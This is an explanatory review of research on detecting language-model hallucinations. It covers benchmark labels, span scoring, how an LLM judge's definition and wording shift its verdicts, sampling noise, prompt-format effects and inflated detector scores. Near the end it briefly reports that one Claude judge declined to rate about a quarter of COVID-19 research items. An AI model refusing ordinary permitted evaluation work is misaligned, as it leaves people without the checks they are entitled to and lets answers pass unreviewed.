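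A benchmark's labels determine which mistakes count and which types of mistake can be scored separately. HaluEval labels an answer only as hallucinated or not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of contradictions and 30% of unsupported additions. Its recall is 84% on a benchmark where nine in ten errors are contradictions, and 36% on one where nine in ten are additions. The difference looks like an unexplained failure to generalise unless the benchmark labels the two types separately, as RAGTruth does, so that a researcher can see both rates.

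The unit used to mark errors can have an even larger effect. In one example from the paper, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence. If an annotator marks "in 1908" as the error in the Curie answer and the detector marks only "1908", the detector scores 0 under exact matching. If the benchmark counts shared characters, the detector's precision is 1 and its recall is 4/7, for an F1 of 0.73. A sentence-level benchmark would give it a score of 1 because both marks are in the same sentence.

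Belikova and Rykov measured how well annotators agree on Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated parts of the same outputs. They treated one person's marks as a prediction and scored them against the spans that most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.29 when spans had to match exactly and 0.65 when scored by shared characters. A detector that scores 0.3 on exact spans may therefore be doing about as well as a person, and judging it against a perfect score of 1.0 would badly underrate it.

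They also propose a measure that gives full credit when a predicted span lies entirely inside a marked one. It handles the "1908" case well, but a detector can get a perfect score by marking a single character inside each error, so they recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

### From these generators to frontier models

Most of the answers behind these results come from old or small models. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's deliberate errors, AuthenHallu's conversations date from 2023, and the strongest model in RAGTruth's question-answering part is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. TRIVIA+ comes closer to current systems because its largest model is a commercial one from 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters, which the researchers can't name for legal reasons.

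Detectors may be more or less accurate on a 2026 frontier model's answers than on these. A stronger generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to find, but the judge can also be a stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Qwen-3-32B.

The detectors with the highest average scores in OpenHalDet read hidden states, which outside users of a frontier model can rarely see. Those users could run the benchmark's text-only detectors, but these had average AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.69 on Llama-3.2-3B.

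## Does rewording the detector's own instructions change its verdicts?

Outside users of a commercial model can check its answers with a judge, but two people will rarely write the same instructions for that judge. Their prompts can define hallucination differently, or differ only in wording and layout.

As the cerulean example showed, a good judge should change some of its verdicts when the definition changes. But if only the wording changes, such as from "factually correct" to "accurate", a changed verdict means the judge is unreliable. If a study changes the definition and the wording together, we can't tell which one changed the verdicts.

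### Changing what counts as a hallucination

Valjakka and colleagues used the 900 answers they had labelled by hand to test the effect of the definition. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. The human labels follow the factual-correctness test.

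Seven judges then labelled the same answers twice, with access to the reference both times. The first run used a faithfulness prompt that also ruled out outside knowledge, and the other used a factual prompt that explicitly allowed correct additions.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels. The first number in each cell is for the faithfulness prompt and the second is for the factual prompt.

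| Judge | Llama-3-8B answers | Gemma-2-9B answers | Mistral-7B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
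| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 combinations. It changed most when GPT-5.4 judged Mistral's 300 answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 hallucinated answers and 144 of the 147 correct ones. It therefore agreed with the human labels 52% of the time, but a judge that flags 99% of answers would agree 51% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.52 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.02.

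Kappa hides which kind of mistake a judge makes. These rates follow from the study's error counts, added up over the three generators.

| Judge | Correct answers flagged: faithfulness prompt | Correct answers flagged: factual prompt | Hallucinations missed: faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations missed: factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
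| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

The factual prompt made all of these judges flag less often. For GPT-5.4, the large drop in false alarms far outweighed the additional missed hallucinations. If its error rates stayed the same at a 10% hallucination rate, 39% of its flags would be correct under the factual prompt, compared with 13% under the faithfulness prompt.

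The references are often only a word or two long, so almost any full sentence contains something they don't support. A strict entailment model flagged 94% of the correct answers for this reason. GPT-5.4 seems to have done much the same with the faithfulness prompt because its instructions told it to, so we shouldn't conclude that it is a poor judge when given that prompt.

One experiment supports this explanation. Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers and had them judged again with the faithfulness prompt. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the extra details caused more than half of the false alarms in that set.

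Claude Opus 4.7 received the same faithfulness prompt and flagged only 17% of the correct answers. It may have accepted true additions despite the definition, but the study doesn't identify the cause. This leniency helped its scores because the human labels also accept true additions. Claude's scores changed little, so it was less sensitive to this change of definition, but that might be a problem for an operator who wants strict faithfulness to a source. Nobody in the study labelled the answers by that standard.

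Llama-3-8B erred differently. Under the factual prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers and raised only two false alarms. It had passed a check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a false detail added, so it could apply the rule in easy cases. It may have failed on real answers because it lacked the knowledge to recognise false details and accepted whatever the reference did not clearly contradict.

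### Separating the criterion from the layout

The faithfulness prompt was a short definition, while the factual prompt had numbered rules and a decision tree of up to five yes-or-no questions. This extra structure could in principle also have caused the higher agreement.

Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by writing two more prompts. One put the faithfulness criterion into rules and a decision tree, and the other reduced the factual criterion to a short definition. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers under each of the four prompts, in a single run that mixed them together. These are the kappas for the full set of answers.

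| Criterion | Short definition | Rules and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.305 with the short layout (95% confidence interval 0.240 to 0.369) and by 0.434 with the structured one (0.371 to 0.494). Adding structure to the factual prompt raised kappa by only 0.025 (0.000 to 0.053). The criterion therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and a two-sentence definition is enough to produce most of it.

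Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa by 0.104, but kappa measured agreement with factual-correctness labels, so the drop doesn't mean the prompt was worse at judging faithfulness. False alarms rose from 266 to 317, which would be expected if the decision tree made GPT-5-mini apply the strict definition more consistently. The structured version also stated the definition more clearly, so the change may not be due to layout alone.

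Switching the criterion changed 30% of verdicts with the short layout and 34% with the structured one, while switching the layout changed 4.3% under the factual criterion and 9.9% under the faithfulness criterion. The 4.3% is about 39 answers. Since errors fell by 11, the structured layout must have corrected about 25 verdicts and made about 14 correct ones wrong.

Some of those changes would probably have happened without a new layout. With the structured factual prompt, the detector made 124 errors in the study's main run and 116 in this later one, using the same model and answers. Repetition alone therefore changed the count by eight, not much less than the 11 errors that separate the two layouts. On Llama-3-8B's answers, kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811 between the two runs. The experiment ran each prompt over the answers only once, so it can't separate the small effect of layout from this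 noise, but the effect of the criterion is far too large for noise to explain.

A third version of the factual prompt had a longer decision tree and a special rule for questions whose reference answer is something like "unknown". With this version, GPT-5-mini's kappa changed by −0.012 to +0.020 depending on the generator, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More detailed instructions therefore help little once the prompt has the right definition.

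### What changes without a reference answer

All seven judges had an answer key, which is normal when labelling a benchmark but not when checking a live chatbot.

A judge without a source can't apply the faithfulness criterion, so whoever writes its prompt must instead decide whether it should flag claims it can neither confirm nor refute. A judge told to flag them would catch more fabrications about obscure subjects, but would also flag more true statements about those subjects. The results of Valjakka and colleagues suggest that this decision will matter more than the wording of the rest of the prompt, but they didn't test this.

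In retrieval-augmented generation and summarisation, the judge has a source and should usually check faithfulness to it, so the factual prompt would be the wrong one. If the human labels were based on faithfulness, the ranking of the two prompts could reverse. The prompt should match the labels and the task, so a factual prompt is not always better.

Longer answers might also reduce the benefit of a good prompt. Under the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the human labels disagreed with them on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of the 258 answers that hit the length limit and stopped mid-sentence. Human error may explain part of this increase, since one person supplied the labels and long answers contain more to check. But on the cut-off answers, agreement between the two human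 annotators fell from a kappa of 0.83 to 0.75, while GPT-5.4's agreement with the main annotator fell more, from 0.79 to 0.56. The study covers only English questions with short references, and its longest answers are only about a paragraph long.

### Equivalent wordings

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) held the criterion fixed and changed only the phrasing of the instruction. Its benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The task closest to hallucination detection uses 250 true or false statements from TruthfulQA. One version of the instruction begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Is the following statement accurate?" Both ask for YES or NO, and the statement stays the same.

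Each of the 25 judges saw every item four times, twice with one wording and twice with the other. The repeats show how often a judge contradicts itself when nothing has changed. The main measure subtracts that noise:

cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

A negative number means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. The table shows the factuality results for five of the judges.

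| Judge | Same wording repeated | Two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | −1.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | −3.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | −4.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | −11.4 points |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | −14.0 points |

The average over the 24 judges with stable enough repeats was −5.7 points, or roughly one extra changed verdict in every 18. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat differences under two points as too small to matter in practice. The average difference is clearly larger than that, even after accounting for similarities between models from the same company. The researchers chose the two-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it is reasonable but not independent of those results.

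These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. A judge that answered YES to every statement would be 100% consistent but catch no false ones. But when a judge changes its verdict on a true-or-false statement, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 11.6% of statements, so its error rate averaged across the two wordings must be at least 5.8%.

Researchers can easily mistake a new question for a new wording, as happened in the benchmark's first version, since withdrawn. It included a factuality prompt that asked whether a response contained errors, so YES meant that the response was bad, while under the other prompts it meant that the response was good. A judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly was counted as inconsistent. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was almost the same for every model, which Bellibatlu and colleagues took as a sign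 that the benchmark was at fault.

The rebuilt version automatically checks that both prompts in a pair use the same answer options with the same meaning. But no one has independently confirmed that the paired prompts are equivalent, so small shifts in meaning could explain part of the remaining effect. No OpenAI model was tested, so a direct comparison with GPT-5.4 isn't possible.

Rewording affected ratings much more than it affected yes-or-no verdicts. When judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, rewording caused an average loss of 18.1 points. Merging the five ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so most of the difference came from having more options to move between. For hallucination detectors that return a risk rating instead of a label, a small shift from 3 to 4 may do no harm if the operator only ranks answers, but it matters if the threshold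 lies between those two numbers.

### Wording effects and random variation

Many judges run at temperatures above zero, so a verdict can change between two identical calls. Unless a study accounts for this, changes that would have happened anyway may look like effects of the wording.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared two prompt templates on ten questions. For each question, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two responses 20 times under each template, and the majority choice counted as the verdict. The verdict differed between templates on two of the ten questions for one judge and three for the other.

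The evidence for the 25% change rate is thin. Even if the 20 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%, and they are not, because both judges saw the same ten questions. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than phrasing. The responses were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a changed preference was more likely and matters less.

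Chance probably accounts for some of the five cases. Yagubyan estimated that the majority verdict from 20 calls matches the majority from 50 identical calls about 97% of the time. At that rate, two sets of 20 calls with the same template might disagree in about one case out of 20. This estimate is rough, and the sets would disagree more often on hard questions, but wording still seems a likely cause of most of the changes. The test measured judgments of which response is better, not of whether an answer is hallucinated, so its 25% is not an error rate for detectors.

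Random variation can also hide an effect of wording. If a judge says YES with probability p under one prompt and q under another, the expected value of the consistency measure that Bellibatlu and colleagues use works out for a single item as:

expected cost of rewording = −(p − q)²

Suppose the judge says YES with probability 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.4 under the second. The result is −0.04, a small drop in agreement. At temperature 0, the judge always picks its more likely option, so it always says YES under the first prompt and NO under the second. Each prompt's verdicts are then perfectly repeatable but always contradict the other's, so the result becomes −1, even though the judge's underlying probabilities haven't changed.

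Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in real models in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They collected more than a million judgments from six judges, again mostly on which of two responses was better. They varied the prompt and the order of the responses, and repeated each combination, to estimate separately how much of the disagreement came from the prompt, the order, the combination of the two, and repetition.

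A simple estimate of prompt dependence takes the share of each verdict under every prompt and measures how widely those shares spread. With only a few calls per prompt, the shares differ by chance even when the prompts have no effect. For K prompts and R calls for each prompt and order, the average inflation is:

inflation = (K − 1)/(2KR) × call variation

Call variation is the chance that two identical calls disagree. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B judged each pair under 48 prompts, with four calls for each combination of prompt and order, so the multiplier was 47/384, or 0.122.

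| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that identical calls disagree | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Simple estimate of prompt dependence | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Inflation from chance | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.011 | 0.054 |

Lowering the temperature left the simple estimate of prompt dependence unchanged but raised the corrected estimate almost fivefold. Feng and colleagues found the same direction of change in Gemma4-31B and, for both models, on new items and new prompts. In another comparison, the correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to prompts.

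A detector that gives the same verdict on every call at temperature 0 may still be undependable, because a different wording of its prompt might give the opposite verdict just as consistently. Verdicts can also vary at temperature 0 when the prompt stays the same. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini departed from its own majority verdict 7.9% of the time at that setting, down from 13.9% at temperature 1.

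The software around a judge can have a similar effect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on factuality fell from 100% to 91%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0. The judge was less consistent in every respect, and it looked less sensitive to wording only because its verdicts varied much more between repeats.

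### Why some studies find little effect

Results were more reassuring in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), which built on HalluciGen, a shared task about hallucinations in translations and paraphrases, and tested a range of open models with different prompts. Performance varied between models but was consistent across prompts.

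This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that rewording changes individual verdicts, because overall performance can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a judge misjudges 20 of 100 answers under each of two prompts, with no answer misjudged under both. Its accuracy is 80% both times, yet 40 verdicts have changed. This may not matter to a researcher ranking detectors, but it matters more to a user whose correct answer is withheld because the prompt used a different synonym.

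The choice of metric probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Valjakka and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a new layout for the factual prompt changed 39 verdicts but reduced errors by only 11. The task also matters. A translation judge has the full source sentence, which leaves less room for interpretation than deciding from memory whether a statement is true. A judge choosing between two good responses, as in Yagubyan's test, has the least basis for its verdict.

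Judge strength is a weaker explanation. In the factuality results above, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were much steadier than Llama 3 8B, which suggests that better models are less sensitive to wording. But size alone doesn't predict stability within the Qwen3 family. When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models on factuality, the loss was 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.2 for the 14-billion and 4.4 for the 32-billion, and the order was different on other tasks. When the definition itself changed, GPT-5.4 changed the most and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the least affected, though both were among the strongest judges available at the time.

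The evidence is fairly firm that giving a judge a new definition changes its verdicts more than rewording its instructions with the same meaning. A new definition changed about a third of GPT-5-mini's verdicts. Equivalent wordings lowered agreement on factual statements by about six points for the average judge and by less than two points for the most consistent one. No study here measured both effects on the same judges and the same hallucinated answers, so the exact ratio is unknown.

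### Instructions to reason claim by claim

Some prompt changes alter the judge's procedure but not the definition of a hallucination. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that tell a model to split the text into claims, look for evidence in the source, decide whether each claim follows from it, and combine the results into one verdict. They report that these instructions improved hallucination detection.

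This result is compatible with the finding that a decision tree added almost nothing for GPT-5-mini, because the two kinds of instruction involve different work. The decision tree described how to classify an answer, and the judge had to output only a label and a confidence value. The steps in *CLATTER* require the judge to find evidence for each claim before it decides. These steps should help most when a long answer mixes true and false claims, and least when the answer is a single fact and the reference is one word.

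The result applies to checking against a source. Without one, a judge can split an answer into claims perfectly and still be unable to determine whether they are true. Like every claim-level checker, the method may also miss an error because the judge leaves it out when splitting the text.

Longer reasoning takes more computation and may make verdicts less repeatable. Feng and colleagues found that letting a judge think before answering increased the variation between identical calls. Users who adopt claim-by-claim instructions should measure both accuracy and repeatability, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

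### Testing a detector prompt before relying on it

The most useful step is for the operator to decide, before writing the prompt, how the detector should treat a true statement that the source doesn't mention and a claim that nobody can check. The prompt should then state both decisions. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate fell from 76% to 15% after a change of this kind.

The next step is to label a sample of real answers by the same definition. The sample should include long answers if the system produces them, because agreement was much lower on those. Even 100 correct answers give only a rough estimate of a judge's false-positive rate. If the judge wrongly flags ten of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. An operator who tries several wordings should choose between them on one part of the sample and measure the chosen one on the rest, because the highest of several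 noisy scores usually overstates how well that wording works.

To test the effect of wording, the operator can copy Bellibatlu and colleagues' design and run the detector on each answer four times, twice with each of two equivalent prompts, which takes 800 calls for 200 answers. If identical calls agree 98% of the time and the two wordings agree 93% of the time, rewording changes about five verdicts in 100 beyond the judge's noise. If identical calls agree only 85% of the time, the operator should deal with that noise first, because it can hide the effect of wording. The test should use the same software and temperature as the finished detector.

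Answers whose verdict depends on the wording are good candidates for human review. An operator could also combine the verdicts from several wordings by majority vote, though this means running the detector once per wording and doesn't help if all the wordings share the wrong definition. With an even number of votes, the operator needs to set the rule for ties in advance. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, changing only that rule shifted the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

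A report of a judge's accuracy should include the full prompt, the definition of hallucination behind the human labels, and whether the judge saw a reference or source. It should also give the exact model version, the temperature and the number of calls per answer. For each wording of the prompt, it should list recall, the false-positive rate, and the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun with identical input.

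Refusals and unreadable replies should be counted separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one Claude model declined to judge about a quarter of the items in a set of questions about COVID-19 research, while most other judges declined none. A detector that treats a missing verdict as a pass would let those answers through unchecked, and they would tend to be on sensitive medical topics.

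## Does the format of the prompt behind the answer change detector accuracy?

Two chatbots can send the same question to the same model in different formats. One might wrap it in chat markers, while the other might add worked examples or list the answer options in a different order. So a developer who tunes a detector on one chatbot's answers can't assume it will work as well on the other's.

Like any change to the generation prompt, a new format can change the answer, or the probabilities and hidden states that a detector uses, or both. A judge given just the question and the finished answer is affected only if the answer changes.

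### Changing the answer or changing the measurement

Leaving out the chat template can ruin a model's answer. In an early trial for *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) gave three chat models plain text without the chat markers they had been trained on. The models tended to continue the text instead of answering properly, and adding each model's chat template fixed the problem. A detector tested on the broken outputs would mostly have had to recognise run-on text, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it finds false claims.

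The effect on the measurement is easiest to see with a linear probe, which scores a hidden state h as w·h + b, with w and b learned in training. If a new template changes the hidden state by δ, the score becomes:

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

The last term, w·δ, is the change in the score. If it is the same for every answer, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold may no longer work. Suppose two correct answers score 0.2 and 0.4, two hallucinated ones score 0.6 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Adding 0.2 to every score keeps the AUROC at 1, but the detector now flags a correct answer. If the template instead adds 0.3 only to the correct answer at 0.4, that answer scores higher than one of the hallucinations and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Reporting only AUROC can therefore hide the effect of a format change that would cause many false alarms in use.

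Even trivial edits can alter how a model arrives at an answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, made small template changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and measured how words in the question combined to support the correct answer. Their measure starts with v, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct answer. They mask different words and see how v changes. For the words "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand", where the phrase means a beginner, the simplest version of the interaction effect is:

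I = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither word)

The effect is positive if the two words together support the answer more than the sum of their separate contributions. One test question asked which animal does not lay eggs. After the template change, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

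Qin and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of the important effects in the examples they examined were unstable even when the model's output did not change. They counted an effect as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. This makes it plausible that templates disturb hidden states too, but the changes can cancel out in the final score, so the results don't show that any detector becomes less accurate.

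Separating changes in the answers from changes in the measurement requires a crossed experiment, in which the researcher generates one set of answers under format A and another under format B, then scores both sets with both formats. Any difference between the two scores for the same answers must come from the measurement. The zero-shot and few-shot comparison in *The Illusion of Progress* did not include this cross-scoring.

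An operator can avoid part of the problem by putting every finished answer into the same template before running the scoring model, whatever format the original prompt used. This requires an extra model pass and doesn't remove any differences that the prompt format causes in the answers themselves.

### Stable accuracy with changing answers

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same across prompt formats while many of its answers change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this with 16 open models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured factual correctness, counting any choice other than the listed correct answer as an error. They took the option with the best length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, so the changes they found didn't come from random sampling.

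The researchers changed the format differently for each benchmark. For the medical questions in Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options in 20 ways. For TruthfulQA, they put six worked examples in 50 orders. Wiki-FACTOR, which asks a model to choose the correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, has no options or examples in its prompt, so they used ten automatic paraphrases.

One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant patient being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version made the same mistake on it, and an ordinary benchmark would count the two errors as the same. But when the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

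Ganesh and colleagues use two measures to tell such cases apart. Ambiguity is the share of questions for which at least two formats lead to different answers. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen formats lead to the same answer to a given question.

In this invented example, a model answers four questions in five formats.

| Question | Correct answer | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Format 5 | Self-consistency |
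|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | C | C | C | C | C | 1.0 |
| 3 | D | D | D | D | B | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | A | C | B | C | A | A | 0.2 |

The five formats make ten pairs. For question 3, three pairs agree on D and one agrees on B, so self-consistency is 4/10. The model's answer changes between formats on two of the four questions, so ambiguity is 50%. In each format, the model gets two questions right, so its accuracy is always 50%. But it answers only question 1 correctly in all five formats, so accuracy overstates how often a user can rely on the model.

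The researchers call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. By that rule, question 2 counts as a consistent error, and questions 3 and 4 count as randomness even in the formats where the model gets them right.

The table gives the Med-HALT results for five of the models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 20 option orders.

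| Model | Average accuracy | Spread | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 37.6% | 0.2 points | 58% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 61% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 0.4 points | 38% |
| Bloom-3B | 28.0% | 1.4 points | 70% |

Ganesh and colleagues summarise the Med-HALT results by saying that accuracy varied by less than 0.5% while models changed their answers on more than half the questions. Only four of the 16 models fit both parts of that summary. Accuracy varied by less than 0.5 points for seven models, and ten changed their answers on more than half the questions. Still, every model changed its answer on at least 31% of the questions, so the general finding holds.

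Ambiguity can make answers look less stable than they are because it counts a question as changed even if only one format gives a different answer. Suppose each format has an independent 5% chance of producing an unusual answer. With 20 formats, 64% of questions would get at least one unusual answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though two random formats would agree about 90% of the time. So an ambiguity of 60% doesn't mean that switching from one format to another changes 60% of the answers.

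On TruthfulQA, ambiguity ranged from 14% to 23%, and most errors were consistent, which fits the benchmark's focus on common misconceptions. But reordering worked examples may affect a model less than reordering the options, so differences between the questions may not fully explain the gap between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT.

The Med-HALT models were also fairly weak, with average accuracies between 28% and 40%, so many of their answers were probably guesses. A stronger model should be nearly undecided on fewer questions, so a new format should change fewer of its answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct had the lowest ambiguity of the 16, which fits this explanation but is only one case.

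### Uncertainty scores and consistency

A detector that measures uncertainty might pick out answers that depend on the format more reliably than answers that are wrong. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four simple scores:

- the perplexity of the chosen option
- the entropy of the model's preferences across all the options
- the similarity between the hidden state for the question alone and the one for the question with its answer
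- the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the statement is correct

They call the last one SelfCheck, but it doesn't compare several sampled answers as SelfCheckGPT does.

For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged a score separately over correct and incorrect answers. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences between the paired averages tended to point in the same direction. They then repeated the test to compare prompt-agnostic with prompt-sensitive answers. They ran each kind of test 12 times, once for each combination of four scores and three benchmarks.

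Scores differed significantly at the 5% level between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in six. On TruthfulQA, all four scores separated answers by consistency, but none separated them by correctness. This is expected when many errors are misconceptions that the model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy also misses.

The results suggest that the scores from these techniques follow consistency more reliably than correctness. Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness is too strong, because half of the correctness tests were also significant, including three of the four on Med-HALT.

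How the models choose an answer probably explains part of this pattern. When two options have nearly equal scores, a small change in format can change which one the model picks, and the entropy across the options is also high. The closeness of the scores does not determine whether the chosen option is true.

A small p-value indicates that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure how well a detector separates individual answers. Some correctness results also changed when the researchers lowered the consistency cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7, even though that cutoff shouldn't affect which answers are correct. For entropy on TruthfulQA, the p-value rose from 0.063 to 0.396. The exact p-values therefore need some caution.

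The researchers measured how answers change across formats, but not how a detector's accuracy changes, because they calculated every detection score with each benchmark's default prompt. The results therefore don't show whether a detector's AUROC would stay the same or vary widely across the 20 option orders.

### Different wording can retrieve different evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation, rewording a question can also change which documents the system finds. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on Wiki-FACTOR and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Their retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so replacing a word with a synonym can change the ranking.

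Retrieval reduced errors overall, but it also made some previously consistent answers depend on the wording. For example, without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose the false statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. When retrieval was added, it found a document with the correct year, 1989, for some paraphrases but not others, so self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This drop was partly an improvement, because the model now sometimes gave the right answer.

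On Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for 24% to 29% of the questions that a model consistently got right, and for 69% to 75% of those it answered inconsistently. This fits the idea that unstable retrieval causes unstable answers. The evidence from FEVER is weaker because paraphrasing changed the document for at least 80% of questions in every group. The researchers didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some changes in retrieval may have been appropriate.

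Paraphrasing a prompt can change which documents are retrieved, and this matters for any detector that checks whether an answer is faithful to them. If an answer claims that Tarracino retired in 1992, one paraphrase may retrieve a source that contradicts the claim, and another may retrieve a source that doesn't mention his retirement. The detector may then give the same claim two different scores. To test the effect of the answer's format alone, a researcher would also have to keep the retrieved documents fixed.

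### When the input contains the correct answer

A badly built input can make a detector look almost perfect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) audited 22 detection methods, most of which read hidden states, on 12 open models and six datasets. It reports that for four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the input contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. In the Curie example, the model would see both 1911 and 1908 before the detector read its hidden states. A detector could then do well by comparing pieces of text, which it couldn't do in normal use because nobody would supply the right answer.

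Not every study that uses these datasets builds its inputs this way. OpenHalDet took HaluEval's questions but had its own models write new answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used three controls to find inflated scores. The main one is a text-only detector called TxtEmb. It turns the hallucinated and reference answers into lists of word weights, with rare words weighted more heavily, and measures how similar the lists are. If a method's AUROC was within 0.05 of TxtEmb's, they treated the result as a likely artefact of the input. They also resampled the test examples 1,000 times to get confidence intervals, and shuffled the labels 30 times to check that the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

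The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two datasets include answers in the input. The researchers classify the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench (questions from several fields), as freely generated. CAA compares a hidden state with the average difference between correct and hallucinated answers. HaMI learns from several sampled answers, and activation variance measures how much hidden states differ between samples.

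| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| CAA | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
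| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that some methods reach an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00 when the input contains the answer and fall to near chance when it does not. Their most direct evidence comes from rerunning DRIFT, their own detector, on HaluEval with answers that the model had generated freely. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

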